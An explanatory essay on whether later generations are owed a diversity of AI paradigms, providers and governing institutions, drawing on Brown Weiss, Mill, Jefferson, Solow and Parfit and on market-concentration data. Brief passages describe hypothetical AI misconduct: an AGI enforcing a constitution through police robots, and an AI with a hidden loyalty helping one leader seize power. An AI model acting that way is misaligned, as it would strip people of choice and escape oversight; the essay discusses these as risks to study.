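# Diversity of AI paradigms, providers and institutions as an inheritance for later generations

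## What does it mean to leave later generations a diversity of AI?

Much of today's artificial intelligence rests on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. Training one is expensive, so few organisations do it, and most of them use similar methods. One worry is that a single fault could now reach many users at once. Another concerns successors, meaning the people, and possibly other minds, who will live with the AI systems and institutions that the present generation leaves behind. If AI development settles on a few models, one technical approach or one governing body, successors inherit fewer alternatives. The second worry is that this harms or wrongs them, even if the system they inherit is a good one.

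In its simplest form the argument runs as follows:

1. AI development is narrowing, towards fewer approaches, fewer developers and perhaps fewer rule-making bodies.
2. Some of the narrowing will last, because later people will find it very costly or impossible to undo.
3. Successors will have needs that nobody alive can foresee, and a discarded alternative would have met some of them better than whatever survived.
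4. Each generation owes its successors a reasonable range of options.
5. So the present generation should keep alternatives available.

The claim about what generations owe one another is easy to leave out, but without it the argument derives a duty from facts alone. The other premises are also needed. If the narrowing were temporary, successors could diversify again themselves. If people today could foresee what successors will need, they would do better to pick the system that suits those needs and perfect it. The conclusion leaves open how many alternatives to keep and how much to give up for them.

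*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the factual premises, although its subject is control rather than inheritance. It defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that humanity has stayed resilient because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons, so no single shock makes them all fail. If people delegate more and more decisions to a few similar models trained on overlapping data, mistakes that used to vary from person to person will be shared across those models. The paper adds that, in extreme cases, a loss of control could be irreversible and close off futures that people would have wanted, which makes the argument relevant to later generations.

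*Culture in the Code* (2026) likens today's AI to the single-crop forests of scientific forestry. These forests were efficient at first but later proved more vulnerable to disease and storms, and their soil degraded. The damage became visible only after several generations. Forests are not evidence about AI, but they illustrate how a choice can benefit the people who make it and harm those who come later. The same work borrows the philosopher Yuk Hui's word "technodiversity" for the plurality of technologies that single-crop thinking overlooks.

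*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in AI itself, where systems already tend to converge on similar architectures, training regimes and evaluation criteria. This convergence may increase efficiency now but reduce adaptability later. The paper also notes that convergence has benefits, since deep-learning architectures developed for language turned out to help predict protein structures, and a common framework lets such discoveries spread quickly between fields.

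### Paradigms, providers and governing institutions

"Diversity of AI" can mean a diversity of paradigms, providers or governing institutions. A paradigm is a general technical approach to building AI, with its own architecture, training method, tools and specialists. The leading example is the large language model built on the transformer, a neural-network design that processes text by weighing how relevant each piece is to the others. A provider is an organisation, such as OpenAI, that trains AI models and offers them to others. A governing institution makes or enforces rules that affect AI. One example is the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, which monitors competition among developers of foundation models.

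The numbers of paradigms, providers and institutions vary independently. If five competing companies all build transformers, there are five providers but only one paradigm. Companies can also share more than an architecture. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes companies that repeatedly adopt the same base models, training data and even tokenisers (the component that cuts text into units a model can process), partly because they prefer "proven" systems and partly because a few large providers dominate the market. A customer who buys from five software firms may therefore get five products built on the same base model.

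Diversity of one kind can exist without diversity of another. One big laboratory could keep several paradigms alive, and its board could then end them all with a single decision. One world regulator might license a hundred providers, or fifty national regulators might oversee one dominant provider.

Another company competing to build a massive model adds a provider, but probably not a new paradigm for what AI should be. According to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), developers organise production around individual massive models, benchmarks rank individual models, and people who hope for superintelligence mostly imagine it as a single model.

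Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model. A thousand organisations can then use it without asking its developer, and copies can remain available after the company that made it closes. This reduces dependence on one provider, but the number of different models stays the same unless someone substantially alters a copy or trains another model.

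### Variety, balance and disparity

The diversity of two collections of AI systems can be compared by their variety, balance and disparity. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that ecologists, economists, energy planners and others all use some combination of these three properties when they describe diversity. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the whole is divided among them, and disparity is how much the types differ from one another. Each is necessary for diversity, but none is enough alone.

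Stirling's examples show that counting the options can mislead as a measure of diversity. Twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity system that runs in equal parts on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is less diverse than one with an equal mix of coal, nuclear and renewable energy, though its list of sources is longer. Disparity, or how much the options differ from each other, can also mislead on its own. A system with three very different sources that gets 90% of its power from one of them may reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three more similar sources.

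Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 1, and the score falls as firms share the market more evenly. Five AI providers with 20% each score 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the score is 0.65. Neither score would change if all five switched to the same architecture, because the formula uses only market shares.

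To account for disparity, one can take each pair of providers, multiply their two shares by a number for how different they are (0 for identical, 1 for wholly unlike), and add up the products. Suppose five providers have equal shares and near-identical models, so that each pair differs by 0.1. The ten pairs give a total of 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. Two equal providers with wholly unlike systems score 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so this measure rates the two as much more diverse than the five.

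The weak point is the number for difference. Stirling accepts that it depends on perspective and doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way. Two transformers from rival firms may look nearly identical to an engineer but quite different to a Welsh speaker if only one handles Welsh well.

He also cautions enthusiasts that diversity is a property of a whole system, though advocates often invoke it to support one option they favour for other reasons. He adds that diversifying on purpose usually means putting resources into options that seem to perform worse, and may mean giving up some standardisation, accountability and economies of scale.

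Redundancy, which people often confuse with diversity, means having several units that can do the same job, whether or not they differ in kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines both terms for nuclear plants in its glossary. It allows redundant units to be "identical or diverse" and reserves "diversity" for redundant units with different attributes, which make it less likely that one cause disables them all. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives a household example. Someone who must not oversleep sets several clock radios, which protects against one faulty radio, but a single power cut disables them all because they all plug into the wall.

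Ten data centres that run copies of one model likewise protect users against a fire in one building but not against a flaw in the model. This is usually called a monoculture, meaning that many users rely on the same system, or on systems so alike that they make the same errors. The IAEA's list of relevant attributes includes different design teams and different manufacturers, so five companies that share an architecture may still supply some diversity, though how much would have to be measured.

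### How a narrowing can last

The premise that some of the narrowing will last depends on two related ideas, path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that early, sometimes accidental, events shape present outcomes. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how a past decision can influence later ones, for instance by making one choice more expensive than another. Lock-in is the stricter form, in which leaving the current path has become very costly or impossible.

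*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws on earlier social science to argue that lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and small chance events. For example, a hospital group that has built its records, staff training and contracts around one AI model might keep it even after a better one appears, because switching would mean retraining everyone at once and renegotiating with every partner that made the same choice. The paper includes architectures, datasets, interfaces and the choice between open-weight and proprietary platforms among the early decisions that will shape what AI later becomes.

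Ideas can become locked in, just as equipment can. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) compares a scientific field to a walker who only steps downhill and so ends up in the nearest hollow, though a deeper valley may lie beyond the ridge. AI that speeds up research within existing frameworks makes them harder to leave with each year of faster results, and according to the paper, most AI for science currently works this way. Rules can become locked in too. *Expert Assessment* applies the term "governance lock-in" to regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental effects.

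### Conservation of options

The moral premise comes from environmental law. In 1989 Edith Brown Weiss, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, proposed three principles of fairness between generations. Under conservation of quality, each generation must pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. Under conservation of access, it must give its own members fair use of what they inherited and keep that access open for those who follow. Under conservation of options, it must keep the natural and cultural resource base diverse enough not to "unduly restrict the options available to future generations", as she writes in the United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*.

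*Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources* (Brown Weiss, 1993) uses the example of a trust to show that diversity and quality can change independently. A trust is a fund that one person manages for the benefit of others, and this one holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps these for worse energy and computer companies, the fund loses value but stays as diverse as before. If the trustee puts everything into a single oil company, the fund may keep its value but becomes much less diverse. Brown Weiss says that either choice weakens the trust. A generation that merged all its AI work into one excellent system would resemble the trustee who bought only the oil company. Whether later generations have a claim to a range of options as well as good results is a separate moral question.

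Under the principle, each generation should leave its successors a secure and flexible base to use as they see fit. This does not require predicting what they will prefer, which Brown Weiss considers difficult if not impossible. The principle also allows change, as long as diversity is preserved on balance. Land under solar panels cannot grow crops for the time being, but the panels may save scarcer fuels, and new technology that creates substitutes for old resources also conserves options. Brown Weiss urges much more caution over a dam or mine that would destroy something unique, but she also warns against using concern for future generations to block change indiscriminately.

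Brown Weiss had soils, rivers, species and cultures in mind, so applying her principle to AI extends it. The closest she comes to AI is a list of acts likely to infringe the rights of later generations, which includes destroying essential knowledge, libraries and gene banks. One of her tests for such acts is whether people could reverse the effects only at unacceptable cost, which is very close to the definition of lock-in.

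Her principle is awkward to extend to AI because it entitles each generation to diversity comparable to what earlier generations enjoyed, and no earlier generation had foundation models. The baseline could be today's range of AI systems or the much wider range of human practices that AI is starting to replace. The wider baseline would require much more diversity, and Chin and colleagues seem to assume it when they worry about a few models replacing human decision-makers.

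### Why a technology is not a species

When a species dies out, its design is lost except in whatever seed or tissue people have stored. A technology is easier to recover, because people can write its design down and others can rebuild it. People can archive the papers and code behind an abandoned AI paradigm, or the parameters of an open-weight model, for decades at little cost, much as they keep seeds in a gene bank. Outright extinction should therefore be rare in AI, and lock-in will mostly be a matter of expense and delay.

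The archive does not hold everything needed to revive a method, though. Researchers who know its undocumented tricks retire, manufacturers stop making the chips it ran on, and the departments and companies that trained people in it close. Institutions may be even harder to restore. A parliament could quickly re-enact an old regulator's founding law, but then need years to rebuild the staff, precedents and public trust that made the regulator work.

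People can lose skills once they rely on a tool. In three randomised trials by Chin and colleagues, people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then withdrew without warning. In the fraction task, those who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for those who had never had it. The trials tested individuals on school-style exercises, so they do not show that a whole profession would lose its skills.

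Losing a skill does not always mean losing an option. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, as Chin and colleagues point out, but matches have made people better at lighting fires, as long as matches remain available. If an AI system that everyone relied on became unusable, a written design for a rival would help later generations only if they could train the people and rebuild the tools it required before they needed the rival system.

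## Why would later generations be owed alternatives and not only good results?

Brown Weiss would presumably object to a generation that left behind only one excellent AI system, as she objects to the trustee who bought only the oil company. Defenders of the objection can argue that present people do not know what their successors will want, may be wrong about what is good, and have no right to rule the people who come after them. They can also argue that a variety of cultures may be worth having for its own sake. The economist Robert Solow defended a rival view, under which one system could be enough if it were good enough.

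### Not knowing what successors will want

Brown Weiss's own argument, the most practical, is that when nobody can predict what later people will need or value, a varied inheritance is more likely than a uniform one to include something that suits them. If each generation owes the next the means to pursue its own aims, it should pass on that variety and let the next generation choose.

In her United Nations University essay, she imagines a generation that does not know where it will fall in the sequence of generations. It would want to inherit the Earth in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation did, with at least as good access to it. This reasoning supports duties to preserve quality and access, but not diversity. She argues for diversity separately, on the premise that it makes a resource base robust, as when some species survive a shock that kills others. She also mentions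 theoretical work suggesting that more complex systems can be more fragile. Diversity is therefore a means to robustness in her argument, and the duty to preserve it weakens wherever a single option would be more robust.

A single flexible option might also serve later generations' unknown wants better than several alternatives would. People who do not know what a friend would like often give money, because the friend can turn it into almost anything. Foundation models are a little like money, since people can adapt one model to many uses. Suppose each of three alternatives has an independent 30% chance of meeting some unforeseen need. The chance that at least one meets it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a single system with a 70% chance would be better to leave them. A fourth alternative raises the figure to 76%, which makes the set better than the single system. But if all four fail on the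 same needs, the chance stays at 30%. Not knowing what later generations will need is therefore a reason to keep alternatives only when they differ in what they can do and the single system is not too far ahead.

The argument also assumes that successors will form their preferences independently of the people who came before them. The philosopher William MacAskill questions this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects that after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, most new minds will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. Parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. The present generation would then know what its successors want because it had chosen their preferences, and one system could satisfy them perfectly. Many people would still think something had gone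 wrong, but they could not explain it by saying that the present generation didn't know what its successors would want.

### Room to discover moral mistakes

One reason is that the designers might have chosen the wrong values. The present generation is probably mistaken about some moral questions, as slave-owning societies were. People find such mistakes partly by comparing different ways of living, and they have little to compare if everyone lives under the same arrangements. So later generations will need some surviving alternatives to correct the errors they inherit.

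The classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people are fallible and mostly hold half-truths, so there should be "different experiments of living" to show in practice what each way of life is worth. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths". In his account, its classes and nations tried to force one another onto their own road, mostly failed, and in time accepted the good the others offered. He contrasted Europe with a China that had supposedly stood still for thousands of years, which is poor history, but his reasoning does not depend on it.

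Mill's defence of diversity has two conditions that matter for AI. First, he called diversity a good only until people become much better at seeing all sides of the truth, and someone who expects AI to greatly improve moral judgement could say that this time is coming. Second, he defended experiments that people make at their own risk, in matters that do not mainly concern others, whereas a country's choice of AI for its courts or army concerns many other people. His argument therefore supports having a choice of AI tutors more strongly than having a choice of AI weapons.

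MacAskill applies similar reasoning to the very long run. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) warns of "value lock-in", an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a sympathetic review in Reason, says he wants a "morally exploratory" world with free speech, fairly free migration and political experiments such as charter cities, which set their own laws. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, one of his later essays argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target. If so, a civilisation that commits to one course early has probably chosen the wrong one. Undirected variety would mostly miss the target too, so exploration helps only if people can recognise a better course and switch to it.

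MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries reflecting before it does anything irreversible, and to limit competition between value systems in the meantime. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself freeze values, and probably much faster than open competition would. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. MacAskill accepts part of the problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox": people must fix some institutions in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson's criticism seems right about central enforcement, but it does not refute the case for diversity and, if anything, is a reason not to put a single body in charge of protecting it.

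The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), objects that preserving many values in order to explore them is different from accepting that people will go on disagreeing, which also requires tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views. For example, a religious community may want an AI system faithful to its own law without meaning it as an experiment for everyone else's benefit. If exploration were the only reason to preserve that system, humanity could abandon it once there was nothing more to learn from it.

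### Rule by an earlier generation

Another objection to designed successors is that the designers had no right to decide for them. Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields but do not own it. He thought that generations relate to each other as independent nations do, so no society can make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law. From a table of deaths by age, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, and he concluded that every law expires after 19 years. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that much of the letter was commonplace at the time.

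Jefferson foresaw the reply that successors could simply repeal any law they disliked. He answered that factions, bribery, unequal representation and private interests get in the way of repeal, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that needs repealing. His answer also applies to an AI system that later people are legally free to abandon but cannot afford to replace.

Madison made the best objection in his reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790). He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. Improvements made by the dead create an obligation for those who benefit from them, and some debts, such as those for repelling a conquest, serve the unborn. He warned that laws that kept expiring would unsettle property, breed factions and might leave the country temporarily without a government. He preferred to assume that people consent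 to existing laws unless they object. A good AI system is also an improvement made by the dead, and later generations would have little reason to complain about inheriting something useful. Still, Madison welcomed Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb" on a generation that might burden its successors. His objections apply much more to making laws expire automatically than to preserving later generations' ability to abandon what they inherit.

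Modern republican philosophers, most famously Philip Pettit, define freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in the other's choices, whether or not he uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The dead seem unable to dominate anyone, since they can no longer decide to interfere, but Forethought's essay describes how AGI might change that. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of police and military robots, and store copies of it in several places. It could also periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A government would not need all of this at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to make itself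 secure for another twenty, and then for forty.

It is very uncertain how likely this is. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Hanson is more sceptical. He says that firms, cities and software can in principle last for ever, but their values often change, and software decays. Reloading the original AGI would partly answer his objection, but this assumes that engineers can give an AGI a fixed goal and verify that it still has it, which they cannot yet do reliably. "Domination by the dead" is probably too strong a phrase for ordinary market dominance, where no machine enforces anyone's will.

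Jefferson's argument supports a right of exit. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill quotes him to support a proposal that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or a set amount of computation. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. A renewal date for a single AI system could formally satisfy Jefferson's argument, but a right of exit also requires a working alternative, because a vote on renewal means little if there is nothing to switch to.

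Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without the consent of living or future people. Anyone who chooses which AI systems to preserve does something similar. Some influence over later generations is unavoidable, but leaving them several usable systems decides less on their behalf than leaving them one.

### Variety valued for itself

Brown Weiss observes in the United Nations University essay that the law treats the extinction of an entire people as worse than the murder of the same number of people from several groups, each of which loses only a minority of its members. Since the number of deaths is the same, something else must explain the difference, and it may be the value of the way of life that died with the people. If distinct ways of life are valuable in this way, and AI systems increasingly pass on languages, manners and beliefs, a single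 system used everywhere could destroy something valuable even if its users liked it.

Mill comes close to this when he says it is good that there should be differences "even though not for the better". But his reasons concern what variety does for people. It lets them find a life that suits them and helps them notice the faults in their own way of living.

A culture survives only through people who live by it. If they freely give it up, a duty to preserve it would require some of them, or their children, to keep living by it against their wishes for the sake of the world's variety. Few people would accept that. The argument that diversity is valuable in itself also may not show that later generations are owed it, since the death of a language may be bad even if no one had a right to inherit it. And the argument covers only part of AI's diversity, because it is hard to say that a training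 algorithm is valuable in itself, as Welsh may well be.

### Solow's rival view

In a 1991 lecture, "Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective", Solow argued that the present generation owes its successors a general capacity to be as well off as it is, and no particular thing. In "An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability", he argued that sustainability must mean preserving productive capacity indefinitely, so people may use up a non-renewable resource if society replaces it with something else. On this view, a country may fell its forests if it invests the proceeds in industry that is worth as much.

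The economist John Hartwick made this more exact in 1977. Consumption can stay constant while a non-renewable resource runs down if society reinvests the rents (roughly, the income left after extraction costs) in machines and other reproducible capital. The rule works only if the new capital can replace the resource.

On Solow's view, a generation may let rival AI systems disappear as long as the remaining system leaves later generations at least as able to live well. It need not guess their preferences or maintain technology that nobody uses. Brown Weiss cannot easily reject this view outright, because she accepts that new technology can replace old resources. Solow made exceptions for unique places such as Yosemite, which a neural-network architecture does not closely resemble.

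In ordinary use, a better AI paradigm can mostly substitute for an older one. Nobody needs an older method of machine translation once a newer one translates better in every respect. But an alternative can also serve as a fallback when the main system fails or reaches its limits, and improving the main system does not provide that, just as making a ship faster does not replace its lifeboats. Solow could accept this and count the fallback as part of society's productive capacity. His dispute with Brown Weiss then becomes largely empirical, because it depends on how likely the main system is to fail in a way that the alternative would survive, and on how quickly people could rebuild a discarded alternative from its archived design.

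Institutions are harder to substitute. Some can do their job only because they are separate. If a government merged an appeal court with the court whose rulings it reviews, the merged court might have better judges, but it could not provide an independent review. MacAskill's proposals for Forethought include buying military AI from several providers, as one safeguard against a small group using it to seize power. A single provider could not replace that safeguard, even if its AI were better. People also value having a say in how they are governed, apart from what the government delivers. They might have reason to want a wise foreign governor gone even if he raised everyone's income. Solow's measure leaves out self-government, which mattered most to Jefferson, unless being "well off" includes it.

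### Who would have the complaint?

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), challenges any claim that consolidation harms distant generations. Each person exists only because a particular egg and sperm met at a particular time. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist than would have otherwise. Suppose the present generation consolidates AI, and a woman born in 2200 has a good life but few alternatives. She would never have been born if people today had kept more options open. Consolidation has not made her worse off than she would have been, so it is hard to say that it harmed her.

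Brown Weiss answers that generations hold rights as groups, whatever the number and identity of their members. A sceptic can ask what a group right protects if violating it never leaves any member worse off. A simpler reply is that people can be wronged without being made worse off than they would otherwise have been. A builder owes a sound staircase to whoever lives in the house fifty years later. A tenant who falls through it has a complaint, even if using better wood would have set off events that prevented her birth. Whoever lives in 2200 might likewise be entitled to a reasonable range of options, in which case consolidation could wrong them without making them worse off.

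The reply works for the staircase because people broadly agree on what a sound one is, but there is no comparable standard for a reasonable range of AI systems. The duty also offers little guidance on leaving more than the minimum. However, the problem does not arise for children who are already alive, and some of the lock-in that MacAskill fears would happen within their lifetimes.

### Alternatives not worth passing on

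Any sensible duty to conserve options must let people discard some. Abolitionists removed the option of slavery, and nobody thinks they wronged later generations by doing so. Brown Weiss forbids only undue restriction of options and judges diversity on balance. Mill wanted free scope for different characters, but only "short of injury to others". Keeping some options would also leave people with fewer choices. One of Forethought's examples is an AI system with a hidden loyalty to one leader, which could help him take away everybody else's choices.

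Rivalry is a harder case, even apart from the safety objections to having many developers. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, points out that MacAskill praises military rivalry between states for the innovation it brings, yet fears that a great-power war could end in human extinction. Defenders of AI diversity face a similar tension, because the competition that preserves alternatives could also produce a conflict that destroys them.

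Disapproval alone is a poor test of which options to drop. Many contemporaries of the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay regarded him as an eccentric, and a generation that removed everything it found wrong-headed would have removed views like his. Serious harm to others is a narrower test that preserves more options. A generation can also sometimes keep the knowledge of a rejected practice without the practice itself, as historians do with the records of slavery. This is harder with AI, because anyone who has a dangerous model's stored parameters and the computers to run it can put it back into use.

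## How concentrated is AI development now?

The argument for keeping alternatives begins with the claim that AI development is narrowing. The evidence is fairly good for ownership of computing power and much weaker for models. An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers. Some companies design chips and others manufacture them. Data-centre owners buy the chips, developers use the data centres to train models, websites distribute some of those models, and other firms build applications on the models.

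### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Economists call the inverse, 1 ÷ 0.30 or about 3.3, the effective number of firms, because the market is as concentrated as one shared equally by 3.3 firms. Competition authorities usually square percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.30 into 3,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, the level for about 5.6 equal firms.

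How concentrated AI development appears depends heavily on what counts as the market. Google designs AI chips and installs many of them in its own data centres, so its share can look much smaller when measured by chip sales than by computing power owned.

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, an American designer of AI chips, held more than half of the market for data-centre graphics processors in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). However its rivals divide the rest, a share above half puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 0.25, which makes the market more concentrated than one with four equal firms. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier.

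Nvidia does have competitors. AMD has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI laboratories, and Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. The research organisation Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google trains its leading models on them, so a developer can do without Nvidia if it can afford to design its own chips.

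TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, is harder to replace, so having three chip designers gives little protection against an earthquake or a war in Taiwan. Smaller designers may also struggle to buy parts. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory, which its rivals also need.

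Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These totals give only a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is lowest if the five companies have equal shares and countless tiny owners hold the rest. For the end of 2025, that minimum is 5 × 0.142², or about 0.10. The effective number of owners, which is the inverse of the index, was therefore at most about 13 in early 2024 and at most about ten at the end of 2025. The true numbers are lower because the five companies' shares are unequal.

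These estimates are approximate. Epoch AI counts each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak computing power. It is much more confident about Nvidia's sales than about Amazon's in-house chips, and its ownership data miss some owners.

More recent sales suggest that the trend may have slowed. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Growth rates from Tom's Hardware imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier, so smaller cloud companies and other businesses have been catching up. But Nvidia's sales do not include Google's TPUs, so hyperscalers could still be gaining a larger share of all computing power.

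The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had AI computing capacity equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026 and, tentatively, that the leading laboratories used less than half of it. In principle, others could use the rest to train rival models or try other paradigms, if the owners were willing to rent it out. Epoch adds that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share in the next few years.

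### Why costs favour a few model developers

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means that one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little. If training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year, a developer with 10 million customers spends $110 on each in the first year, while one with 200 million spends $15. The larger developer can profit at a price that would bankrupt the smaller one. It can also adapt the same model to law, medicine and programming, probably for less than three specialised firms would spend training separate models.

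Training has also required more and more computation. In *Neural Network Effects*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek summarised a later paper with Vipra, which found that the computation used to train frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. At that rate, a newcomer that waits two years needs about 17 times as much computation to match the leaders. Cheaper chips offset part of this increase, but training a frontier model still cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2024.

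Newcomers also have less data to work with. Unused public text is running low, and Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Vipra and Korinek's earlier study, gives an estimate that 79% of major American news sites had blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Google, Microsoft and Meta own large private collections of data that new firms cannot copy. A popular model can widen the gap, because its users produce data that help the developer improve it, and the improvements attract more users. Few people know how to build these systems, and competition to hire them has driven up pay.

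Vipra and Korinek think network effects are weaker for AI models than for social media, where each new member makes the service more useful to the others. They worry more about users who stay with a familiar system out of habit, and about what they call "intelligence feedback loops", in which a leading firm uses its AI to build the next version sooner. If these loops became strong enough, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

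None of this had produced monopoly prices by late 2024. The cost of generating output with OpenAI's models had fallen by 92% since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and some observers thought that the leading laboratories barely covered the cost of running their models. Price wars benefit current customers but do not fund the training of new models. Unless investors keep covering the shortfall, some developers will have to merge or leave the market. Current price competition is therefore weak evidence that there will be many providers later.

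### Few leaders, but a contested lead

A market is contestable if new firms can enter it easily enough to take customers from existing ones. A concentrated market can still be contestable. For example, a town's only bus company may keep fares low because a rival could start running buses next month. Even a market with five established firms may not be very contestable if entry costs $10 billion. Vipra and Korinek accept that AI may end up with only one or a handful of leading developers. They recommend that regulators keep the market open to new entrants and, where competition remains weak, regulate the leaders somewhat like public utilities.

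For later generations, how easily new firms can enter the market probably matters more than how many firms exist in any one year. If entry stays affordable, later generations can create an alternative that the present generation failed to leave them.

Recent competition among the leading AI companies is fairly encouraging. The lead on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Such frequent changes make it unlikely that the market is already tipping towards monopoly. But the lead can pass among the same few companies, so these changes are poor evidence that a newcomer could join them.

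By October 2024, according to Korinek's summary, 14 companies had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. GPT-4 was 19 months old by then, so the count includes companies that had caught up with an old model but could not match the newest one. One of the 14, xAI, was a recent entrant, but its founder, Elon Musk, was unusually rich, and his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in February 2026.

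Open-weight models are better evidence that the market is contestable. They trail the leading closed models by only about four months, so a new company can start from a free model instead of paying for its own training run. But that lag is an average and may be larger for particular kinds of work. The supply of open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to give away models that cost a great deal to train. If they stopped, the gap would grow with every new closed model.

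Market shares can also make firms look more independent than they are. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The Authority feared that firms that control essential inputs might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition.

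### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Open-weight models reach many of their users through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion on 3 September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that more than 18 million people used the site to share over 3 million models and a million applications. By that count, applications and adapted models are widely dispersed, but people find them largely through this one site. Many of the 3 million models are presumably small variations on the same base models.

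Huang promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and that its users would not need Nvidia's chips. Rival chip designers still have reason to worry, because they use Hugging Face to test and optimise their own hardware. Commenters cited by The Indian Express point out that Nvidia could make the site's models run fastest on its own chips, which would not break the promise about access. Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

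Commitments to openness can change with the people who make them, or with their circumstances. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. Delangue has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", yet his company agreed to the sale a year later. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, about ten weeks after making his promises. Delangue pledged to keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, but the resignation raised doubts about whether Nvidia's next leader will share that aim.

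If Hugging Face became less open, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, and other sites could host copies. Persuading millions of developers to publish and search somewhere else would take longer.

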